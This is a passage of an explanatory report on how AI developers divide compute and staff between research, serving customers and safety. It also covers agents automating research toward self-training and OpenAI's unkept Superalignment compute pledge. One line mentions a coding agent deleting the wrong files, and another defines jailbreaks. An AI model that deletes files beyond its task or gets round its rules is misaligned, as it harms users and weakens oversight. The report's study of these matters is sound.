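The R&D totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share-sale documents, and OpenAI's is an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Because developers pay for a model's research months before its release, Denain and Wu matched each Chinese company's spending with the models it released one quarter later.

They then applied their cost formula to each final run, taking the number of operations from Epoch AI's database of models. A run of 7 × 10²⁴ operations, on chips rated at 989 trillion operations a second that achieve 23% of that speed and cost $2.10 an hour, works out like this:

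7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.23 × 3,600) × $2.10 ≈ $18 million

That is about 8.5 million chip-hours. The uncertain inputs are the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve, which Denain and Wu put at 15% to 35%, and the price per chip-hour, which they put at $1.50 to $3.00. The run costs $8 million at 35% and $1.50, and $39 million at 15% and $3.00. They ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn values. Each simulation used the same speed and price for every model, because they reasoned that these depend mostly on the market at the time. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel out, making the final range look too narrow.

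Sometimes the number of operations is uncertain too. The median estimated cost of MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, is $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu treat 12.2% as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs but not the research that led to them.

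The estimate for reinforcement learning is also weak. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips achieve 5% to 20% of their rated speed at this stage, but their appendix gives 1% to 10%. Using the appendix's range would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning, because its geometric midpoint is about a third of the main text's.

The R&D totals are also uncertain. Denain and Wu give $141 million for twelve months at MiniMax, while a separate breakdown by Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If the second figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and final runs took a smaller share. For Z.ai, the same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. With spending growing that fast, the share spent on final runs depends heavily on the assumed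 gap between research and release.

Most of these uncertainties don't change the broad conclusion that final training runs took less than half of R&D compute. To reach half, OpenAI's final runs would have to have cost more than five times the estimate, Z.ai's four times and MiniMax's a little over twice. But the estimates cover only one year at each of the three companies, and only OpenAI was at the frontier. Its figure is from 2024, before the large increase in compute for reinforcement learning, so it may be a poor guide to a frontier developer's budget today.

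Final training runs' share of spending also differs from their share of operations, because experiments waste more chip time. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers fix errors or set up the next test. If final runs take 10% of the money and use chips at 30% of their rated speed, while everything else uses them at 15%, final runs perform 18% of the operations. Planners need the share of operations to work out how large a run the budget allows, and the share of spending to work out what a new model costs.

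### Anthropic's split between R&D and customers

Press reports put Anthropic's training costs at $4.1 billion in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. The cost of serving customers is inferred from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as direct costs. Those costs could include things other than compute, so the true serving figure may be lower.

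A rough estimate based on Anthropic's prospectus is that most of the $8.9 billion the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

| | R&D compute | Serving compute | Serving share | Revenue per dollar of serving compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | $1.67 |
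| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Over $5.9 billion | Under $3.0 billion | Under 33% | Over $5.40 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | $1.39 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | $3.00 |

If the two Anthropic rows are comparable, the company was earning revenue about seven times as fast in early 2026 as in 2025, while its spending on serving customers only about doubled. Lower serving costs, fuller use of chips and higher-priced models could all have contributed to this gap. Nearly all the rest of the extra compute went to research, and the rate of spending on research almost tripled.

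### The revenue-to-compute ratio

Anthropic told investors that it wants to keep increasing its revenue per dollar spent on compute, which reached $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The company calls this "compute efficiency", according to Tully.

| Quarter | Revenue, billions | Compute, billions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 | $0.9 | 0.4 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.8 | $1.4 | 0.6 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 | $2.0 | 0.7 |
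| Q4 2025 | $2.1 | $3.0 | 0.7 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 | $3.4 | 1.4 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 | $5.6 | 2.1 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 | $9.9 | 1.7 |

In *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, Parekh (2026) calculated the earliest ratio, $2.51 of compute spending for each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter. Several of the other compute figures are approximate because they are derived from growth rates reported by Parekh, Strauss and O'Reilly, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). They suggest that Anthropic spent a little over $7 billion on compute in 2025, compared with the $6.8 billion given in press reports.

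The ratio is the product of two numbers that can move in opposite directions:

Revenue ÷ all compute = (revenue ÷ serving compute) × (serving compute ÷ all compute)

For 2025 this gives 1.67 × 0.40, or about 0.66. For the first half of 2026, with serving at a third of the total, it gives roughly 5.5 × 0.33, or 1.8. On these estimates, the whole improvement came from earning more per dollar of serving compute. Anthropic could have raised the ratio above 5 by stopping all research, which would have made it look extremely efficient for a quarter or two.

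An investor also can't tell from the ratio how heavily the chips are used. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't publish how many tokens it processes for customers, what it earns and spends per token, or how much of its contracted capacity has arrived and is in use. A rising ratio could therefore mean higher prices, heavier use of the chips or better software. Oil and gas producers have to report their output, average price and average cost, and Strauss and O'Reilly want similar rules for AI developers, starting with a common definition of a token.

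Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Adding that back would raise the third-quarter ratio only from 1.7 to about 1.8, assuming customers had bought just as much at the old prices. Most of the fall in the ratio had other causes, including the expensive short-term compute Anthropic rented that quarter.

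Changes in accounting will make the ratio harder to compare over time. Anthropic has mostly bought cloud services, which it records as an expense when the capacity becomes available. It is now leasing more equipment, and accountants spread the cost of leases over time. The ratio could therefore change even if the chips and customers stayed the same.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because companies can account for cloud sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue and pays for the compute. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of such sales as revenue and paid for none of the compute. For example, a developer might earn $100 from direct sales using $100 of compute, and sell another $100 through a cloud partner using $30 of compute. Its ratio of revenue to compute cost would be 1.54 under Anthropic's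 method and 1.20 under OpenAI's old one.

That warning applies to the figures for OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in testimony cited by Epoch AI that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026. Its forecast revenue of about $36 billion is 0.7 times that amount, roughly the same ratio as Anthropic's at the end of 2025.

### Research now or revenue now

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than five dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving compute, and customers wanted more than it could supply. Yet it used over two-thirds of its compute for R&D. Extra serving capacity would probably have earned less per dollar than this average, but the split suggests that Anthropic's managers placed a very high value on research.

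Developers have a commercial reason to spend compute on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). The company would not lose all of that revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many customers would keep using the older models. How many left would depend on what rivals released in the meantime.

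Suppose a developer can move $1 billion of compute from research to customers and earn $3 billion from it, but doing so delays the next model by a month. The move is profitable if the new model would bring in $2 billion a month more than the old one, but not if it would bring in $4 billion a month more. The new model's total revenue, which tends to appear in forecasts, overstates the cost of the delay because part of it only replaces sales of the old model.

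Research and revenue don't always conflict, since a developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to serve. The table uses the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues, again with both exponents set to 0.3, to calculate how much training text a smaller model would need to match the loss of the $225 million run of 10²⁶ operations.

| Model size | Training text | Training cost | Compute per token served |
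|---|---|---|---|
| Full (0.91 trillion parameters) | 18 trillion tokens | $225 million | 1 |
| Half | 44 trillion tokens | $270 million | 0.5 |
| Quarter | 205 trillion tokens | $631 million | 0.25 |

Halving the model's size costs an extra $45 million and halves the serving bill, so it pays if serving the full-size model would have cost more than $90 million. Anthropic spent up to $3 billion on serving in six months, so a popular model would pass $90 million very quickly. Going from half to a quarter of the original size costs another $361 million and pays only if the full-size bill would have been above about $1.4 billion. Training the quarter-size model also takes a huge amount of text, and repeated or generated text might not work as well as new text. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of text is enough, because the loss from the model's small size alone is too high.

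A planner who expects too few customers therefore ends up with a model that is expensive to run just when chips are scarce.

### Who decides

A developer should ideally give each chip to the use that would gain most from it, but nobody knows what an experiment is worth until it is over. Research teams therefore have to rely on judgment when they ask for chips, while sales teams can cite waiting customers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said little publicly about how they decide between these requests. There is more evidence about how their larger rivals and parent companies divide chips between businesses.

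Half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as content recommendation systems. Cloud customers pay market rates to rent chips, so Google's managers can at least put a price on the chips that DeepMind's researchers use.

Meta has no comparable outside rental price to guide it, because its research competes for compute with the systems that choose ads and posts. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI put the split between the two at roughly half and half in mid-2025. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved sharply towards frontier AI and promised the new research division "industry-leading levels of compute". He was recruiting top researchers at the time, so he may have settled part of the allocation to hire them, before anyone had weighed up particular experiments.

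In 2026, SpaceX instead rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The data center had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of what SpaceX's own AI division had been using at the end of 2025. SpaceX was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, so it may have expected to give up little research. Still, it judged that rent from a competitor was worth more than the research it could have done with those chips.

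### What a follower can save

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a developer that learns this from others could avoid much of the cost. A company that knew every detail of OpenAI's 2024 training recipes could have repeated the final runs for less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. A more realistic follower might spend as much on its own experiments as on the final runs, for a total still below a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

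Denain and Wu describe several ways a follower can learn from a leader. Ideas spread through papers and rumours, and sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A follower can also train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

If followers save mainly on exploration, final runs should make up a larger share of their R&D compute. MiniMax's share, 22.6%, fits this prediction, but Z.ai's, 12.3%, is close to OpenAI's. Even MiniMax's result depends on its video model, Hailuo, and MiniMax is unlikely to have learned much about making video from exchanges with Claude, a language model.

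The share of R&D compute spending that goes to final training runs is a weak test of how much a follower saves by copying. A follower that copies a more efficient recipe saves on its final run as well as on its experiments, so the share can stay the same while the total falls. MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs and Z.ai about $7.10, compared with $9.40 at OpenAI, but their total R&D compute budgets were only 3% and 4% of OpenAI's. That gap partly reflects what they learned from others and partly their smaller, weaker models. Separating the two effects would require comparing the full R&D cost of reaching the same level of capability, and the three companies' products are too different for that.

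The possibility of cheap imitation affects how much exploration is worth paying for, because a leader has to earn the money back before followers offer something similar at a lower price. Anthropic already makes most of its revenue within six months of a model's release, so a follower that needed a year to catch up would do it limited damage, while one that needed three months could take a large part of the return.

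## Planning staff numbers alongside compute

A developer also needs people who can decide what to run on its chips. Staff cost much less than the chips, but experienced researchers are scarce, so managers have to guess well in advance how many people they will need to use next year's compute.

### Headcounts and pay

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* reports that its staff had earlier grown from 85 to 300 within a single year, apparently 2023. If that date is right, Anthropic's staff has since grown about 2.8-fold a year. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, so each employee has more and more compute to work with. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $7.5 million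 per employee on compute, at an annual rate.

OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 people in the same early year. Recent figures are harder to find, and Epoch AI notes that its staff counts for both companies are older than its revenue figures. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial record of job adverts, counted 749 open roles across 33 OpenAI teams on August 21, 2026. The ten oldest had been open for between 1.8 and 3.2 years, so the total is a poor guide to how many people OpenAI expected to hire that year.

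Outsiders know even less about the AI divisions of larger firms. Google DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 include its total spending on staff, but economists took its headcount from estimates by PitchBook, which sells business data.

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). That is an average of $106,920 per employee per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. The average uses the headcount at the end of the quarter, so it understates the cost per person if Anthropic was growing during the quarter.

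Much of this pay is in shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% excluding share-based pay and donation-matching charges. That margin implies about $1.1 billion of share-based pay, or roughly two-thirds of the $1.7 billion if both figures cover the same people. Paying in shares uses no cash, but it reduces existing shareholders' stakes in the company. The donation-matching charges that quarter were larger than the pay bill.

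| | Staff cost | Compute cost | Staff cost per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $1.7 billion | $9.9 billion | $0.17 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $48 million | $180 million | $0.27 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $72 million | $192 million | $0.38 |

The figures for the two Chinese developers come from Epoch AI. Anthropic probably pays far more per person than either, but staff are a smaller share of its costs because it buys so much compute.

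If new staff and compute can't arrive together, it is usually cheaper for the staff to arrive first. At Anthropic, an employee waiting for chips costs about $107,000 a month, while that employee's share of the compute costs about $620,000 a month.

Very high pay for a few researchers can make sense for the same reason. Someone who made $100 billion of chips 1% more useful would be worth $1 billion, provided that nobody else would soon have had the same idea. That is a big condition, and the developer also has to keep the person. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after one year, in September 2026.

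### Researchers without chips

Another researcher may add little if there is no compute for that person's experiments. On the other hand, a bigger team can choose its experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Economists describe both possibilities with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aLʳ + (1 − a)Kʳ]^(1/r), with s = 1/(1 − r)

Y is research output, L is labour, K is research compute and a is the weight given to labour. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if s is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and when they are complements, a shortage of either limits research output.

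Suppose a = 0.5, labour and compute both start at 1, and labour then grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. If s = 2, then r = 0.5 and output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or 4.3 times as high. If s = 0.5, then r = −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5), or only 1.8 times as high. At s = 1 the function becomes LᵃK^(1 − a), the same form as the formula Tadepalli used for Anthropic's research.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Output if s = 2 | Output if s = 1 | Output if s = 0.5 |
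|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No limit | No limit | 2 |

A developer that doubles its research staff gets between 1.3 and 1.5 times the output in all three cases, so s hardly matters for an ordinary hiring plan. But it matters a great deal for a developer that expects AI to supply a hundred times as much labour.

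The same function applies to Larch, the invented developer that ended up with $3.4 billion of research compute instead of the planned $2.6 billion and no money to hire. With a = 0.5, the extra compute raises Larch's research output by 13% to 15%. If Larch could have expanded its staff in proportion, output would have risen by 31%.

For a small change in staff or compute, the weight a matters more than s. Employing 10% more staff in the third quarter would have cost Anthropic about $170 million. If R&D took two-thirds of the compute bill, the same money would have bought 2.6% more research compute. With a = 0.5, the extra staff would raise output by about 5% and the extra compute by 1.3%. Hiring raises output more than spending the same money on compute whenever a is above roughly 0.2, and a is 0.55 in Tadepalli's formula.

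A scarcity of good researchers may explain why developers don't hire many more people. The calculation assumes that the next 530 employees would be as good as the present ones at the same price, and would be useful immediately. Neither is true if good researchers are scarce. Labour may also matter less than Tadepalli's formula implies. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), an earlier analysis of science in general, also assumed s = 1, and adds that if scientists were harder to replace with compute, the best plan might include spending more on them.

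### What past hiring suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure s from what developers had done. They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. A developer that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will choose its inputs so that

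research compute ÷ staff = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)ˢ

If wages double relative to the price of compute, a developer with s = 2 will use four times as much compute per person, and one with s = 0.5 only 1.4 times as much. The slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of compute per person against the logarithm of wages relative to the price of compute is therefore an estimate of s. Whitfill and Wu also fitted a separate constant for each company, because some may be more productive than others.

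In the basic version, the estimate of s, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and the developers had responded by using far more of it per person. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes.

But frontier models had also grown, so researchers would have learned little about the models of 2024 from an experiment that was close to full scale in 2016. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it would allow, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the developer's models. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. This time they estimated s at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory rules out values below zero, but the estimate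 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. PitchBook's headcounts include sales and office staff along with researchers. The wages come from job adverts, salary websites and news reports, except for those taken from DeepMind's accounts and three early years of OpenAI's. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training spending was 1 to 3 in 2024, and assumed the same ratio for every company and year.

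If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the basic estimate wouldn't change. Assuming a fixed ratio does more damage to the second version, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the result depends only on whether developers employed fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices, after allowing for the size of their training runs. They didn't, which could mean that researchers are irreplaceable, or only that fast-growing companies were hiring anyway. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

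The basic version's estimate also depends on the data and method used. When Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, s fell from 2.58 to 1.49. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, just low enough to make compute and staff complements. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but the difference between 2.58 and 0.89 is large for a planner. A developer could learn much more from the randomised trials they hope to run. A company could also run its own trial by giving some teams extra chips and others extra people.

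### AI agents as extra staff

Developers can now add labour without hiring by giving research work to AI agents. The agents run on chips the developer owns or rents, so the extra labour adds to compute spending rather than staff costs.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that pace, a researcher who used $1,000 worth in one month would use $128,000 worth seven months later, more than the average Anthropic employee costs. The pace can't last, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply the value of that use by about 4,000. Epoch AI valued the usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the chips behind it probably cost OpenAI much less.

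Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by June 2026, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). State of Brand, a marketing publication, lists two more results from the same announcement. Claude's success rate on open-ended coding problems had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. On a test of speeding up Anthropic's training code, a May 2025 model achieved about a threefold speedup, while a model Anthropic hadn't yet released achieved about a 52-fold speedup.

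Eight times as much code may produce much less than eight times as much research, because researchers also choose experiments, read results and talk to colleagues. If a researcher spends 40% of the week writing code, and coding becomes eight times as fast while nothing else changes, the same work takes 65% of the time, so the researcher gets through about 1.5 times as much. Instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7 times. Some of the extra code may also be worth less than what engineers wrote when each line took more effort.

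So far, frontier AI developers have added agents while continuing to hire. Anthropic's staff kept growing while Claude took over most of the coding, and OpenAI still had hundreds of open roles in August. Revenue per employee, which some observers cite as a sign that AI companies need few people, doesn't account for spending on compute. Anthropic's was $6.6 million over the previous 12 months, close to Nvidia's $7.2 million, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Anthropic spent about 62% of that revenue on compute, leaving about $2.5 million per employee, which is still high but much less remarkable.

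### Closing the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023, people wrote code and documents themselves. Then they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and dates "20XX?", agents could build and train models themselves.

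Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has been more specific. In May 2026 Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The company's business plan depends on reaching this stage, in Mowshowitz's reading, and Rijo reports that Anthropic based its November warning about accelerated progress on "internal estimates and expectations for future models". The article *RSI Is the New AGI* disagrees, calling the prospect distant and expecting that it will probably take several more breakthroughs. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI that builds better AI.)

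If Anthropic's plan succeeds, the number of human researchers will no longer limit its research, and the value of s will become very important. In Whitfill and Wu's model, AI that fully replaces researchers can set off runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips if s is above 1 and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If s is below 1, progress runs away only if ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible. A developer that expects the first case could plan for much more labour from agents with the same number of chips. In the second case, it would also need more chips for experiments, and the agents would compete for those chips.

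Agents that can do only part of the job leave a different bottleneck, the tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks in which doing more of one can't fully make up for neglecting another. Making agents cheaper therefore helps less and less, because the human-only tasks limit progress, whereas making agents more capable reduces the number of those tasks. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it probably makes automation look easier than it is.

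### Where research still needs people

Anthropic reports the largest gains on work whose results a program can check, such as making training code run faster. On open-ended coding problems, Claude still failed almost a quarter of the time in the June figures, so someone has to catch the failures. Decisions about which experiment to run are even harder to score, because the only full test is to run the alternatives too.

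Anthropic describes closing the loop as a future step, so for now its researchers still have to choose which experiments to run. A poor choice also wastes more compute than it used to, because each employee now directs so much of it. Until agents can choose experiments reliably, a developer probably gains more from hiring people who choose them well than people who mainly write code.

### The limits of fast hiring

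Anthropic's staff has grown an average of 2.8-fold a year since 2023. If it grew at that rate over the past year, about two-thirds of its employees have been there for less than a year. Even if it only doubled, at least half joined in the past year.

Newcomers take time from the people who train them. Suppose, for illustration, that each new researcher works at half speed for six months and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. A team that hires one newcomer per existing member then produces 1.3 times its old output during those months, not twice as much. With three newcomers per member, it produces 1.9 times as much, not four times. The faster a team grows, the further its output lags behind its headcount. In this example, a planner who wants new researchers at full speed when the chips arrive has to hire them at least six months earlier.

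Rapid growth also makes secrets harder to keep. An employee who knows a finished training recipe knows something that may have cost billions of dollars to learn. A developer can limit each team to the details it needs, but then teams can't learn from one another's failed experiments and may waste compute repeating them.

Staff who move to a rival can legally take much of this knowledge with them. Haranas's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026) reports that by June 2026 OpenAI had hired a researcher who led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Turnover also affects the commercial side, because a new head of sales inherits compute orders based on someone else's forecast. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Hires New Chief Revenue Officer After Less Than a Year* (2026) reports that the company hired Dali Rajic from the security firm Wiz in August.

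Companies usually pay staff in shares partly to discourage them from leaving, because staff receive the shares over several years. This works less well once staff are rich. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic employees had a share sale worth $5 billion to $6 billion in February 2026, or about $1 million for every person the company employed that September. The shares have also been easier to value and sell since the stock market listing in November.

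Anthropic's employees may have other reasons to leave. Many joined because of its safety mission, and the company warned investors that morale could fall and people could quit if they felt it wasn't living up to its values, as Nolan reported. A developer under pressure to pay for its compute could therefore make decisions that help it pay but lead staff to quit, and higher salaries wouldn't necessarily bring them back.

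Anthropic also depends heavily on its seven founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, but if enough of them left, control would pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees would then inherit compute contracts running to 2045, which the founders signed based on their own forecasts.

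## How much staff, compute and time goes to safety

Outsiders know very little about how much of a developer's staff and compute goes to safety. Five developers answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The survey included a question about how many technical staff worked on each of their safety research teams, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+".

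### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending covers whatever a developer uses to find out whether its models could do serious harm and to prevent it. Some of it is easy to recognise, such as alignment research, which is research on making models do what their developers intend, and tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

Other work is harder to classify because it also serves the developer's business. A filter that blocks requests for malware protects the public, but it also protects the developer from lawsuits. Good computer security stops thieves from copying a dangerous model, but the developer would pay for it even if the model were harmless, because the model is a trade secret. Customers want software that catches a coding agent deleting the wrong files, even if it never prevents anything worse.

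Suppose Larch, the invented developer with running costs of $6.2 billion a year, spends $60 million on alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities, $150 million on misuse filters and monitoring, and $250 million on security. It could honestly say that safety takes 1% of its running costs if it counts only the first amount, 3.4% if it adds the second, or 7.4% if it counts all three.

A single percentage would hide the differences between staff, compute and calendar time, which are separate budgets. A developer can hire many safety researchers but give them too few chips, or give them plenty of chips but release a model a week after training ends, leaving little time to test it. The evidence on each budget also differs.

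### Staff and money

Z.ai's team works on what the company calls immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). The only published number therefore covers the safety work closest to ordinary product development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. Anthropic's list included alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and a "frontier red team", which looks for dangerous abilities. At Anthropic's average of almost $1.3 million per employee, 100 people on such teams would cost about $128 million a year, excluding the chips they use.

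Even a headcount can mislead if experienced people leave. A company can replace them within months and report the same number, but the new staff may take much longer to learn what their predecessors knew. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) had left by August 2024.

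For its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies on safety, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The 37 indicators cover practices such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, so the grades are weak evidence of how much a company spends on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and Z.ai a D−. SpaceXAI, listed under its old name, xAI, received an F, and the index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. SpaceXAI didn't answer the index's survey, so the experts had less information about it.

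In September 2026, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to independent evaluation of AI models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) uses weaker wording, stating that each company "expect[s] to invest" that much in building capacity for the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards.

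Anthropic's half of the $2 billion pledge averages $200 million a year, about 0.5% of what it was spending on compute in the third quarter. The other half would come from Accenture, which isn't an AI developer. The money is for evaluation, so the pledge doesn't show what Anthropic spends on its own safety teams.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that grew out of the original OpenAI, has committed $25 billion. OpenAI said in its survey response that the money is for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of it within a year of March 2026. OpenAI didn't say how the foundation would split the total, and most of it could go to medicine. The money is also separate from the company's R&D budget, so it is little indication of how many people or chips OpenAI's own safety teams have.

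### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute for safety in mid-2023, when it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received this compute, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

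OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by mid-2023, which was much less than the fifth of its total computing power that journalists often describe. If "secured" meant the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023, the team's share would have been 0.04 gigawatts, or 2% of OpenAI's total by 2025. If it also included capacity OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the share would have been larger.

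The wording is also ambiguous about time. It could mean a fifth of those chips for all four years, or a total equal to a fifth of one year's capacity, spread over four years. The second reading is 5% of the 2023 capacity per year. If the New Yorker's 1% to 2% refers to the same capacity, the team received less than half of even this smaller amount.

In early 2024, OpenAI could have argued that it planned to provide most of the compute later, since it had more than three years left. It could no longer argue this after it disbanded the team. It may have moved the compute to other safety researchers, but no public record shows how much they received. According to Tech Brew, Sam Altman told the New Yorker only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

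Outsiders could check a compute promise if it gave the number of chip-hours per quarter, the type of chip and the teams that qualify. OpenAI promised a percentage of an unpublished total, so the public found out only because people familiar with the team's work told journalists that it hadn't received the compute.

### Testing time

Most of the pressure to shorten safety testing comes just before a release, when a finished model earns nothing until testing ends. According to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, which one of them called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

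OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. To fit six months of testing into a week, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. That is quite possible when a program runs a model through thousands of questions and marks the answers. It is much harder when researchers measure how much a model helps human volunteers. A test in which an agent works on a project for a week still takes a week.

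Critics also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions of a model from before training ended. A former technical employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Testing a checkpoint saves time because training can continue during the tests, but the results may not hold if the remaining training changes the model's behaviour.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had released the same version of their latest flagship model that they had tested in the final round. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that its model card summary hadn't mentioned them.

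The survey also asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before a release. Two developers answered more than two weeks, on a scale from less than one week to more than five. That is longer than the few days reported in 2025, but other testers may have had less time. The answers don't show whether developers' own tests have become longer.

Developers describe their tests in system cards or model cards, which they publish with a new model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what these documents include about outside testing. OpenAI also requires outside testers to get its approval before publishing results of pre-release tests. Readers may therefore learn what the testers found but not which tests they had no time to run.

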